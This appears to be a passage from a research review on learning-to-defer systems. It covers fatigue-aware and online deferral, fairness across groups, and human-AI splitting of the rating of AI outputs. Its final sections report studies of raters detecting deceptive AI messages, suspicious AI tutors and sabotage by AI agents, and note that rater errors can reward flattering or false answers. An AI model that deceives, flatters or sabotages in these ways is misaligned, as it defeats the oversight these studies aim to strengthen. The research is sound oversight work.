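The simulated humans in those experiments tire with the clock, however few cases they receive. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead assume that only the cases a person handles are tiring. Let n be the number of cases the person has handled in the session. Accuracy first rises from w_start to w_peak,

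w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (n / n_peak)²,

until n reaches n_peak. After that, it falls towards a minimum, w_min:

w(n) = w_min + (w_peak − w_min) / (1 + exp[k(n − n_mid)]),

where n_mid is the midpoint of the decline and k controls how steep it is. One of their examples starts at 90%, peaks near 100% and levels off at 70%.

Each handover now makes the next one less valuable, so comparing accuracies one case at a time isn't enough. Suppose the human in the four-region example has the stated accuracy for the first 200 cases they handle and then loses 25 points. If the system defers every case from B and D while the human is fresh, those 200 cases will include about 150 from B and 50 from D, and the system will get about 846 right. Deferring fewer cases from B to leave room for all of D gives 847. Planning ahead adds only one correct answer because the gap between human and model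 accuracy is similar in B and D. If the human were always right in D when fresh, it would add nine.

Zhang and colleagues train their rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of decisions and receives a reward for each correct answer. A penalty keeps coverage close to a chosen level. On four collections of images, the rule was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best earlier method, averaged over all levels of coverage. On one collection, the researchers also varied how fast the simulated human tired. The rule's lead was 5.0 points when the human's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, and 0.8 points when it stayed above 80%.

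These humans are simulated too. In what Zhang and colleagues call a real-world test, they took a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated person classifying images of colon tissue. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery until the next session. A system that handles the easy cases and passes on only the hard ones may tire people faster than this.

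In both sets of simulations, the human's chance of being right depends only on time or workload, not on the case, so H(x, t) is just H(t). A tired radiologist, however, may still recognise a large fracture but miss a small nodule. A rule that took this into account would need H(x, t) for each region at each stage of the day, and designers already struggle to collect enough answers for even one estimate per region.

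### Learning while the human changes

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a system that keeps adjusting its deferral rule while in use, so it needs no fatigue curve or earlier record of drift. One experiment used 100,000 Reuters news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed on the others, and the categories they knew changed over the run. The first expert, for example, knew categories 1 and 2 at the start and 3 and 4 at the end. The experts the system consulted remained highly accurate throughout.

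That change is much slower than an afternoon's fatigue, and the system had 100,000 cases in which to follow it. Mou and colleagues trained their network on sequences of at most 50 steps. The guarantee for the online method also limits its extra loss only relative to the best fixed linear rule. Such a rule can follow drift only if the features include the time or some other sign of the human's condition.

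### Sending cases to the human just to learn

The system has to keep sending a random share of cases to the human, as described earlier for missing answers, for as long as the human's accuracy may change. Checked answers will soon reveal if a person gets worse on the kinds of cases the system defers, but without random checks nobody will notice if they get better on the kinds the model keeps. The system therefore tends to defer less and less. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't tell when a tired expert has recovered.

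The online method explores by sometimes choosing at random among all its options. The version with the guarantee does this at case t with probability t to the power −⅓, capped at one half, which is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. This schedule suits a human whose accuracy is fixed, but it makes the system slow to detect a change late in the run. Because the options include every possible class, the system will also sometimes give a patient a random diagnosis. A hospital would have to limit exploration to handing extra cases to the human.

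In region C of the four-region example, the human is 10 points less accurate than the model. Sending the human 5% of that region means 10 extra handovers and one fewer correct answer per 1,000 cases. Suppose the human then takes a course and improves from 55% to 75% in region C. A system that never sends the human any cases from that region will miss the improvement and lose 20 correct answers per 1,000 cases from then on. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about 45 human answers, which would take 4,500 cases to collect at the 5% rate. Sending 20% of the region would shorten this to about 1,100 cases, but would lose four correct answers per 1,000 cases until the human improves.

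The designer can avoid putting patients at risk by testing the human on old cases from region C whose correct diagnoses are known. This still takes the human's time, and people who know they are being tested may take more care than they do in ordinary work.

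## Effects on accuracy and fairness for different groups of people

When regions are groups of people, such as patients of different ages or races, a deferral rule affects how accurate the answers are for each group. Suppose a clinic sees 800 patients from a majority group and 200 from a minority group. Its model is right for 85% of patients in each group, while its doctor is right for 95% of the majority but only 60% of the minority.

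| Who decides | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Difference (points) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for everyone | 85% | 85% | 0 | 850 |
| Doctor for everyone | 95% | 60% | 35 | 880 |
| Doctor for the majority, model for the minority | 95% | 85% | 10 | 930 |

If x contains no information about a patient's group, H(x) is 0.88 for every patient and the optimal rule defers every case to the doctor. Overall accuracy rises by 3 points, but the minority loses 50 correct diagnoses. A rule that uses group membership leaves the minority's cases to the model, and both overall accuracy and minority accuracy are higher than under the first rule. Accuracy still differs by 10 points between the groups, because only the majority benefits from the doctor.

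People disagree about whether such a difference is unfair, since nobody is worse off than under the model alone. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants favoured equal accuracy when they had no information about how performance differed between groups. When they had this information, their judgments depended on how they interpreted the difference.

Researchers often compare groups by their rates of particular errors instead of overall accuracy. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who get a "yes" among those whose correct answer is "no". *Equalized odds* requires two groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, while *equal opportunity* requires only the same true positive rate. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that improving fairness by one definition may reduce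 it by another, and that the choice of definition often falls to the algorithm's designer.

### Fair components, unfair system

A system that combines a model and a human can treat two groups unequally even if the model and the human each treat them equally. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) gives an example with four equally common kinds of people, all of whom should get a "yes".

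| Person | Group | Model's answer | Human's answer | Answer under the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | A | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | B | No | No | No |

The model and the human each approve half of each group, so both satisfy equal opportunity. They make different errors in group A, so the optimal rule keeps the model's decision for person 1 and defers person 2 to the human, and the system approves everyone in the group. The system still approves only half of group B, because the human makes the same error as the model there and can't correct it. Treating the groups equally would require giving up the improvement for group A without helping anyone in group B.

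Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) prove a general limit on this effect in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*. An ideal rule would give each case to whichever party is more accurate on it. The actual rule's difference in error rates between groups can exceed the ideal rule's difference by at most the error from the actual rule's mistakes in choosing. This limit doesn't support their conclusion that choosing case by case reduces disparities, because the four-person example satisfies the limit and still has a larger disparity than either the model or the human alone.

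Deferral can also give groups different false positive rates when, for example, offensive posts are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a model flags every post that contains a certain slang word, and that 95% of these posts are offensive in one dialect and 60% in another. A human judges 90% of the offensive posts and 90% of the innocent ones correctly in both dialects. If the deferral rule can recognise the dialect, it leaves the first dialect's posts to the model, which is right on 95% of them, and sends the second's to the human. The system then flags every innocent post with this word in the first dialect but only 10% of those in the second. Neither the model nor the human would produce this gap alone, because the model would flag all the innocent posts in both dialects and the human would flag 10% in both.

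Deferring to humans based only on a model's uncertainty may widen differences in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that withholding a model's least confident answers can have this effect, even though it usually raises average accuracy on the remaining answers. Withholding answers worked better with models that were equally accurate across groups when they answered every case.

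### The hate speech experiment

Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with tweets measured the difference in false positive rates between dialects, where a false positive was an innocent tweet that the system flagged as hateful or offensive. A language model had estimated which tweets were in African-American English. The experiment simulated three humans. One was 90% accurate on both dialects, and each of the others was only 75% accurate on one of them. The classifier alone had a difference of 0.226.

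| Simulated human | Human alone | Confidence score method | Joint training | Rule given the human's true error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Less accurate on AAE tweets | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

With the fair human, the confidence score method produced a difference of 0.449, about twice the classifier's. It was also about 93% accurate, compared with 88% for the classifier and 90% for the human, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Joint training and the rule that used the human's error rates produced smaller differences, but still larger than the classifier's.

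A difference of 0.449 means that the system wrongly flagged at least 44.9% of the innocent tweets in one dialect. The simulated human would have wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of any tweets it received, so the classifier must have kept and flagged at least 38% of the innocent tweets in that dialect. This could be because offensive tweets were more common in one dialect than in the other, as in the slang example, but the experiment didn't test this.

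The human who was less accurate on non-AAE tweets had a larger difference than the fair human, yet the confidence score method's difference fell to 0.151. Deferring non-AAE tweets to this human was less useful, so more of the human's corrections may have gone to AAE tweets. The smaller difference came with lower accuracy, 90.6% instead of 93.2%, and joint training with the same human did not reduce the difference below the classifier's.

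### A biased decision-maker and the worst-off group

Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer can make a system fairer. To simulate a highly biased decision-maker, they trained a neural network with a reversed fairness penalty, which rewarded different error rates for different groups. The groups were black and other defendants in the COMPAS data, and patients over and under 70 in the health data. They measured unfairness as the average of the differences between groups in false positive rate and false negative rate.

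Learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a rule with a fixed penalty for each deferral. On COMPAS, most versions of the learned rule deferred fewer than 20% of cases to the biased decision-maker, and the rule could counteract the bias by deferring different shares of cases from the two racial groups.

In the experiment with the inconsistent decision-maker, Madras and colleagues split the defendants into four subgroups by race and age, and the patients into four by age and sex. They measured each system's accuracy on the subgroup where it was least accurate. The deferring systems with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup, although their training included no fairness penalty.

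This is compatible with the hate speech result, partly because the two experiments measured different things. If one group's accuracy rises from 80% to 85% and another's from 82% to 95%, the worst-off group gains while the gap between the groups grows. False positive rates are also calculated only from cases where the correct answer is "no", so the two groups' rates can diverge while accuracy improves for both.

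The human's weaknesses also differed. Madras and colleagues made their decision-maker unreliable on a group that the rule could recognise, so keeping that group's cases away from the decision-maker both improved overall accuracy and protected the group. The fair human in the hate speech experiment was equally accurate on both dialects, so there was no such group to protect. The large difference came from tweets that the classifier kept. The systems with the highly biased decision-maker also had the advantage of training that penalised unfairness directly.

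All the decision-makers in these experiments were simulated, and real differences may be smaller. The 170 online workers recruited by Keswani and colleagues averaged 76% accuracy on AAE tweets and 78% on others, a much smaller difference than the 15 points that Mozannar and Sontag built into their simulated decision-makers. Bias can still matter in other tasks. In a study by Green and Chen that Keswani and colleagues describe, participants who saw a model's estimate of each defendant's risk of reoffending rated black defendants as riskier than the model did.

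### Penalties and group-specific thresholds

The most direct remedy is to add a fairness penalty to the training objective. Madras and colleagues minimised

system's loss + α · ½ · (difference in false positive rates + difference in false negative rates),

where α sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. The penalty has to apply to the system's output, since the four-person example shows that a fair model and a fair human are not enough. It also can't create accuracy that neither party has. In that example, a large enough penalty would make the system reject half of group A without approving anyone else in group B.

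Another remedy is to use different thresholds for different groups. Madras and colleagues gave each group its own pair of thresholds in their two-threshold design. They tried 1,000 random combinations and kept the one with the lowest loss, including the fairness penalty.

Charusaie and Samadi derived the optimal rule for a system that must meet a fairness limit. Take *demographic parity*, which requires the system to answer "yes" equally often in both groups. Let p be the probability that the correct answer is "yes", q the probability that the human will say "yes", and d a charge for each "yes". The system chooses the option with the highest value:

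- the model answers "no": 1 − p
- the model answers "yes": p − d
- the human answers: H(x) − d · q

The charge is positive for the group that would otherwise get too many "yes" answers and negative for the other. Suppose the groups are the same size, the charges are 0.1 and −0.1, and two people from different groups both have p = 0.6, q = 0.3 and H(x) = 0.58. For the first person, the values of answering "no", answering "yes" and deferring are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55, so the system defers. For the second person, they are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.61, so the model answers "yes". Without the charges, the model would have answered "yes" for both.

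A fairness penalty changes both the model's threshold and the deferral rule, so a designer can't make the model fair first and add the best deferral rule later. The optimal rule may also have to decide borderline cases at random, so two people with identical features can get different treatment.

Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on COMPAS using real people's predictions for 1,000 defendants. It produced smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than Madras and colleagues' penalty did, but it was not necessarily more accurate when fairness was not a concern. They also tested it on census data about income, with a simulated human who was 85% accurate on white people and 60% accurate on others. The differences between groups stayed within the limit they chose on new data, and accuracy rose when they loosened that limit.

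### Choosing among people with different biases

If several people are available, the system can send each group's cases to people who judge that group well. Keswani and colleagues simulated 20 people, of whom 15 were less accurate on tweets in African American English (AAE) and five were less accurate on other tweets. They compared ordinary training with *minimax-fair* training, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the higher loss. Minimax-fair training raised accuracy on non-AAE tweets from 89% to 98% without lowering accuracy on AAE tweets, which stayed at 97%.

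With the real workers, minimax-fair training made no difference. Their accuracy differed little between the dialects, so the fair training had less to correct than in the simulation. The classifier alone scored 76% on non-AAE tweets and 80% on AAE tweets. The combined system scored 87% and 83% under either kind of training. Accuracy rose for both groups, but the four-point advantage switched from AAE to non-AAE tweets. The standard errors were 2 to 5 points, so the switch could be due to chance.

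This remedy needs enough people who are good at judging each group. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) analyses what happens when most of them share a bias. Suppose that 80% of the available people can only guess on one group's cases, the other 20% can only guess on the other group's, and everyone is right on all other cases. A system that starts by picking people at random will at first be right on 60% of the first group's cases and 90% of the second's. To do better, it has to learn who is reliable on the first group, but only a fifth of the people it picks early on will be reliable on that group.

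### Using group membership in the rule

In the invented clinic, the minority received 50 fewer correct diagnoses when the rule did not use group membership. But Keswani and colleagues point out that policy or privacy restrictions can make group membership unavailable. Leaving protected characteristics out of a decision model is called *fairness through unawareness*, and *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) notes that this may become a legal requirement in the United States. Yet the law also addresses *disparate impact*, meaning different effects on different groups, which a rule can have without using group membership.

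Using group-specific thresholds requires knowing each person's group at every decision. Keswani and colleagues' minimax-fair method requires this information only during training, and so does a system proposed by Zhang and colleagues. The latter trains a separate model for each group and a network that chooses among those models and the human, or combines their answers. On four collections of medical images, it had the best overall scores for accuracy and for equality between groups. But the simulated clinicians made random errors, and their accuracy differed between groups only on mammograms, where it was 92% for patients up to 55 and 98% for older ones. The other three tests therefore provide little evidence about how the system would handle a biased doctor.

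A system can distinguish between groups even without group labels. On photographs of skin lesions, Zhang and colleagues' network did not receive the patient's sex as an input. But when it used one of the two models, it picked the one for the matching sex about 70% of the time, so the photographs probably contain some clues to the patient's sex. Deferral decisions can also reveal private information. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the example of a loan system whose pattern of deferrals could leak applicants' demographic details.

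### Unequal access to a human

A rule that protects a group from a biased human also makes that group less likely to see a human. In the clinic, the most accurate rule sends all majority patients to the doctor and no minority patients. Minority patients might reasonably object, because a doctor can explain a decision and some patients may value a conversation even if the diagnosis is less accurate.

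Forcing equal access to the doctor can hurt the people it is meant to help. If the clinic has to send a random 80% of each group to the doctor, the minority gets 130 correct diagnoses instead of 170, and the majority gets 744 instead of 760. Madras and colleagues argue that when a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* leaves open whether it is fair for a model to decide a larger share of one group's cases than of another's.

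A designer can measure how often each group's cases go to a human. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports this share for a model that predicts pupils' answers to mathematics questions and withholds about 20% of its predictions. The model withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for every gender, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. *Knowing When to Defer* attributes the age difference to harder questions and does not treat it as unfair. That reasoning makes sense if a teacher predicts answers to the harder questions better than the model does, but the shares don't measure that.

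The clinic could avoid the conflict by hiring a second doctor who correctly diagnoses 90% of minority patients. The optimal rule would then send every patient to a human, and minority patients would get 180 correct diagnoses instead of 170.

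## Dividing the checking of AI outputs between human and AI raters

The cases in a deferral system can also be another AI's outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also need ratings to measure how accurate or safe a finished model is, and to catch harmful behaviour once people are using it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that if raters make mistakes, training can reward answers that look good but are false or merely flattering. An AI can also do the rating, often more accurately than people. But it may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, and someone still has to confirm that its standards match what people want.

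Human raters are much more reliable on some outputs than on others. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to online raters and to the model GPT-5-mini. When asked whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously, the raters' majority vote was right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the raters were right 44.3% of the time and the model 68.2%. The raters probably did better on the tutor questions because most people have some experience of being manipulated, while few know enough chemistry to check an answer.

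### Checking the facts in an AI's answers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three specially trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers used the majority's judgment as the correct label. The AI rater, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

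The human raters were 475 people from an online platform, who gave each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the human majority decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
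|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | +10.8 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92.4% | about 82.2% | −10.2 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | −7.1 |

The middle row follows from the other two. The published figures are consistent, because humans got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did. Those 30 are 1.6% of all 1,918 sentences, which matches the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%. An appendix to the paper gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. That would shrink the AI's lead on the other 1,638 sentences to about 5 points, but humans should still decide only the 280.

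This uncertainty-only deferral worked because human accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. Those sentences were 15% of the total but contained about 47% of the AI's errors.

The improvement took a lot of human work. The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 each. The raters averaged 25 ratings an hour, so each additional correct label took about two hours of their time.

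The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

### Showing raters what the AI found

The AI rater's searches and reasoning might help or mislead the people who take over its uncertain cases. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of raters, one of which worked without help. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

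| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

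The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the added errors cancelled most of the benefit. Selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. A quotation can be genuine and relevant even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

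MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Thomas Malone as saying that people who are better than an AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The raters here were better than the AI on these sentences, which may be why the quotations helped them. But even when the researchers offered to double raters' pay for 80% accuracy, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted raters on sentences that the AI got wrong.

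The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations so they could take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the whole system reached 91.3%, two percentage points more than with unassisted raters. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may have contributed to this result.

Practice had clearly helped by the next round, when unassisted raters' individual accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Deferring the same 280 sentences to them gave an accuracy of 90.3%, and showing them the quotations as well raised this only to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Because human accuracy changes over time, a designer would have to keep measuring whether the assistance still helps.

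### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for similar gains on a wider range of tasks. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a request, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. That answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

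| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, the share of cases on which a human answer would correct an AI error. The 15.5% is the *risk*, the share on which a human answer would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. An oracle router is wrong only when both sources are, so

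oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity = human accuracy + risk.

Here both sums come to 78.0%. The *oracle gain* is the oracle router's improvement in accuracy over the more accurate of the two sources. The router's accuracy exceeds the AI's by the opportunity and the human's by the risk, so the oracle gain is the smaller of the two, here 12.7 points.

If human and AI errors were independent, the opportunity would be 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. The actual figure is 9 points lower because the two tended to fail on the same items. A second AI's errors would overlap even more with the first's. On the test items, pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave an oracle accuracy of 74.9%, while pairing either model with humans gave 78% to 79%. Humans also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

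The researchers selected tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. There could be much less room for improvement on ordinary AI outputs, most of which may be easy to judge.

### Rules that captured little of the opportunity

Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the human's and the AI's answers using several measures of confidence, such as the model's stated confidence and how often five of its answers agreed. One rule deferred to the human when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. Another picked whichever of the two was more confident, and a third used both confidences to predict who would be right. The last two rules need a human answer to every item, so they don't save any human time.

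The researchers tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of calibrating it and a pairing of humans with a model. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. This comparison is demanding because the better source differs between datasets, and a designer may not know in advance which it is. The best rules using unassisted humans scored about 0.9 points higher than the AI alone over all the test items, with either model.

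A model's internal activity might reveal errors that its stated confidence doesn't. Shi and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals they could read. They trained *probes*, small models that make predictions from another network's internal activity. A linear probe estimated whether Qwen's finished answer was right. A question-only probe used Qwen's activity on the question, before it answered, to predict how much better or worse a human would do.

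| Task | Qwen alone | Humans alone | Linear probe | Question-only probe | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40.3% | 39.9% | 40.3% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 71.2% | not tested | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Factual questions | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Deceptive messages | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
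| Bias and fairness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 46.6% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Household robot requests | 76.9% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Sabotage by AI agents | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

Each probe beat both Qwen and the humans on only two tasks, and by small margins. The question-only probe sent 95.8% of questions to humans and got only 13 more right, out of more than 3,000, than humans alone. It did learn to divide the reasoning puzzles usefully, sending humans all the questions about what a pronoun referred to and nearly all those about cartoon captions, but leaving most puzzles about who was telling the truth to Qwen. This gave 105 correct answers, compared with 96 for Qwen alone and 95 for humans alone.

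### Why deferring by confidence worked better for fact-checking

The AI's confidence has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In Jain and colleagues' study, dividing the sentences at a confidence of 0.62 gives an AUROC of about 0.68, and using the full range of confidence values should do better. Shi and colleagues report 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Overall figures like these can hide tasks on which confidence is useless. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at predicting its errors on three sets of deception questions. On one of these, which asked whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but its confidence stayed high.

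On the robot requests, Shi and colleagues' rule lost 39 human corrections to such confident errors, because it kept the AI's answer when five answers from Sonnet agreed that an unsafe request was acceptable.

Deferring to humans also requires their accuracy to hold up where the AI's falls, which it didn't in Xu and colleagues' study. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 37.7% and the humans' to 35.2%. The humans trailed the model by 2.5 points on these questions, compared with about 21 on the rest. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

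The type of question is part of the explanation. Jain and colleagues combined their raters' finer ratings into two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was right. Individual raters were right on 61.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions had several options or required a written answer, so a human and an AI could disagree and both be wrong. Shi and colleagues also included questions of this kind, and unassisted humans in their study were right on about 76% of the items that Sonnet got right but only 37% of those it got wrong.

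Those two percentages show how hard the deferral rule's job was. Suppose that the AI's confidence predicts human accuracy only through whether the AI is right. Then, at a given level of confidence,

H(x) = 0.76 · M(x) + 0.37 · (1 − M(x)),

and humans are more accurate only where M(x) is below about 0.61. A rule would have to find cases on which Sonnet was wrong at least 39% of the time, and even there the gain from deferring might be small.

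Jain and colleagues tuned one threshold for one task and tested it on the same sentences, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to several tasks together and tested it on new items, including two datasets not used in the fitting. The average calibration error was only 0.04 to 0.09 on the combined tasks, but it was 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. A threshold that suits the combined tasks may therefore be wrong for each task separately.

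On factual questions, the later study did find a substantial gain from combining human and AI ratings. Sonnet alone was right on 81.2% of them and humans on 80.4%, while one rule for combining the two reached 86.2%. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, so a designer who could use Gemini would do better to switch models than to combine Sonnet with humans. Rishub Jain was a lead author of all three studies, so they are not independent tests of the approach.

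### Assisted raters corrected fewer AI errors

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the human answers with those each model gave on its own.

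| Comparison model | Assistance | Human accuracy | Human accuracy on the AI's errors | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | None | 62.5% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet | Candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 72.4% |
| Gemini | None | 62.5% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemini | Smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 71.4% |

With Gemini's help, raters became two points more accurate overall but much less useful as a check on Gemini. They did better on items that Gemini got right, where the system could have used Gemini's answer anyway. A designer who judged assistance by the raters' accuracy would have chosen the smaller questions, even though the best accuracy that any deferral rule could achieve was about five points lower with them.

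Raters who chose from a list of several answers still usually failed to notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. When another answer on the list was correct, they picked it only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the preferred replies. Gemini's smaller questions left raters little to work out for themselves. For the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller ones.

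These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the whole change, because the records don't show that the researchers assigned raters at random. The assistants also lacked web search, which the models in the comparison could use on the factual and cultural questions. That may help explain why Sonnet's candidate answers lowered human accuracy on the factual questions by 26 points. On bias and fairness, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

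Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong could have been due to chance. Dividing the task into smaller questions led to wrong answers on all 17 deception questions in the test. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had Gemini state the overall goal and explain why each smaller question mattered.

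### Recognising the outputs that people judge better

If confidence can't be used to identify the cases where people do better, the content of the cases might help. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements in their data and found that, on factual questions, people did better when a single web search would give the answer, and the model did better when the answer required linking several facts. People detected emotional manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

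Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose between a human and an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, this method scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance, and 15 points below an oracle router. The instructions were also hard to apply consistently. They assigned mechanical tasks to humans and formal reasoning to AI, and adding worked examples changed the model's choice on 20 of 54 truth-telling puzzles.

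Simpler signs of when to defer may work better, including the AI's own answer. In the cultural questions, raters marked each of four statements true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true and disagreed with the humans, the humans were right on 96 questions and Sonnet on 23. When it marked exactly one true and disagreed with them, Sonnet was right on 133 and the humans on 20. Deferring to the humans only when Sonnet marked more than one statement true would have added 73 correct answers across 1,227 questions, or about 6 percentage points. However, 93% of these questions had exactly one true statement, so telling Sonnet this might achieve a similar gain without human help.

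The robot requests offer a more practical example. Excluding the longest tasks, Sonnet accepted 48 unsafe requests that humans correctly refused and 15 safe ones that humans wrongly refused. Sending people only the requests that Sonnet accepted would therefore have added a net 33 correct answers. Sonnet's refusals could stand, because people would have corrected only one and wrongly overturned two. The researchers found these patterns by searching the results, so a designer would need to confirm them on new data.

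### Preference labels

Training from human feedback often uses *preference labels*, which record which of two answers a person liked better. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition more accurate than AI on human preferences. This holds for a person's own preferences, but developers usually want to predict what many other people will like. On 412 test pairs of replies in Shi and colleagues' data, where the correct answer was the original user's choice, other people matched that choice 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%. Neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

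Even so, when humans and Sonnet disagreed about two nearly identical replies, humans were right more often, by 42 to 25. On the other pairs, Sonnet was right more often, by 75 to 28. Software can recognise nearly identical replies in advance, so a rule could send only those pairs to people. In these data, that would have added 17 correct labels, raising Sonnet's accuracy from 53.4% to about 57.5%. Humans were also right more often than Gemini when they disagreed about nearly identical replies, by 38 to 25.

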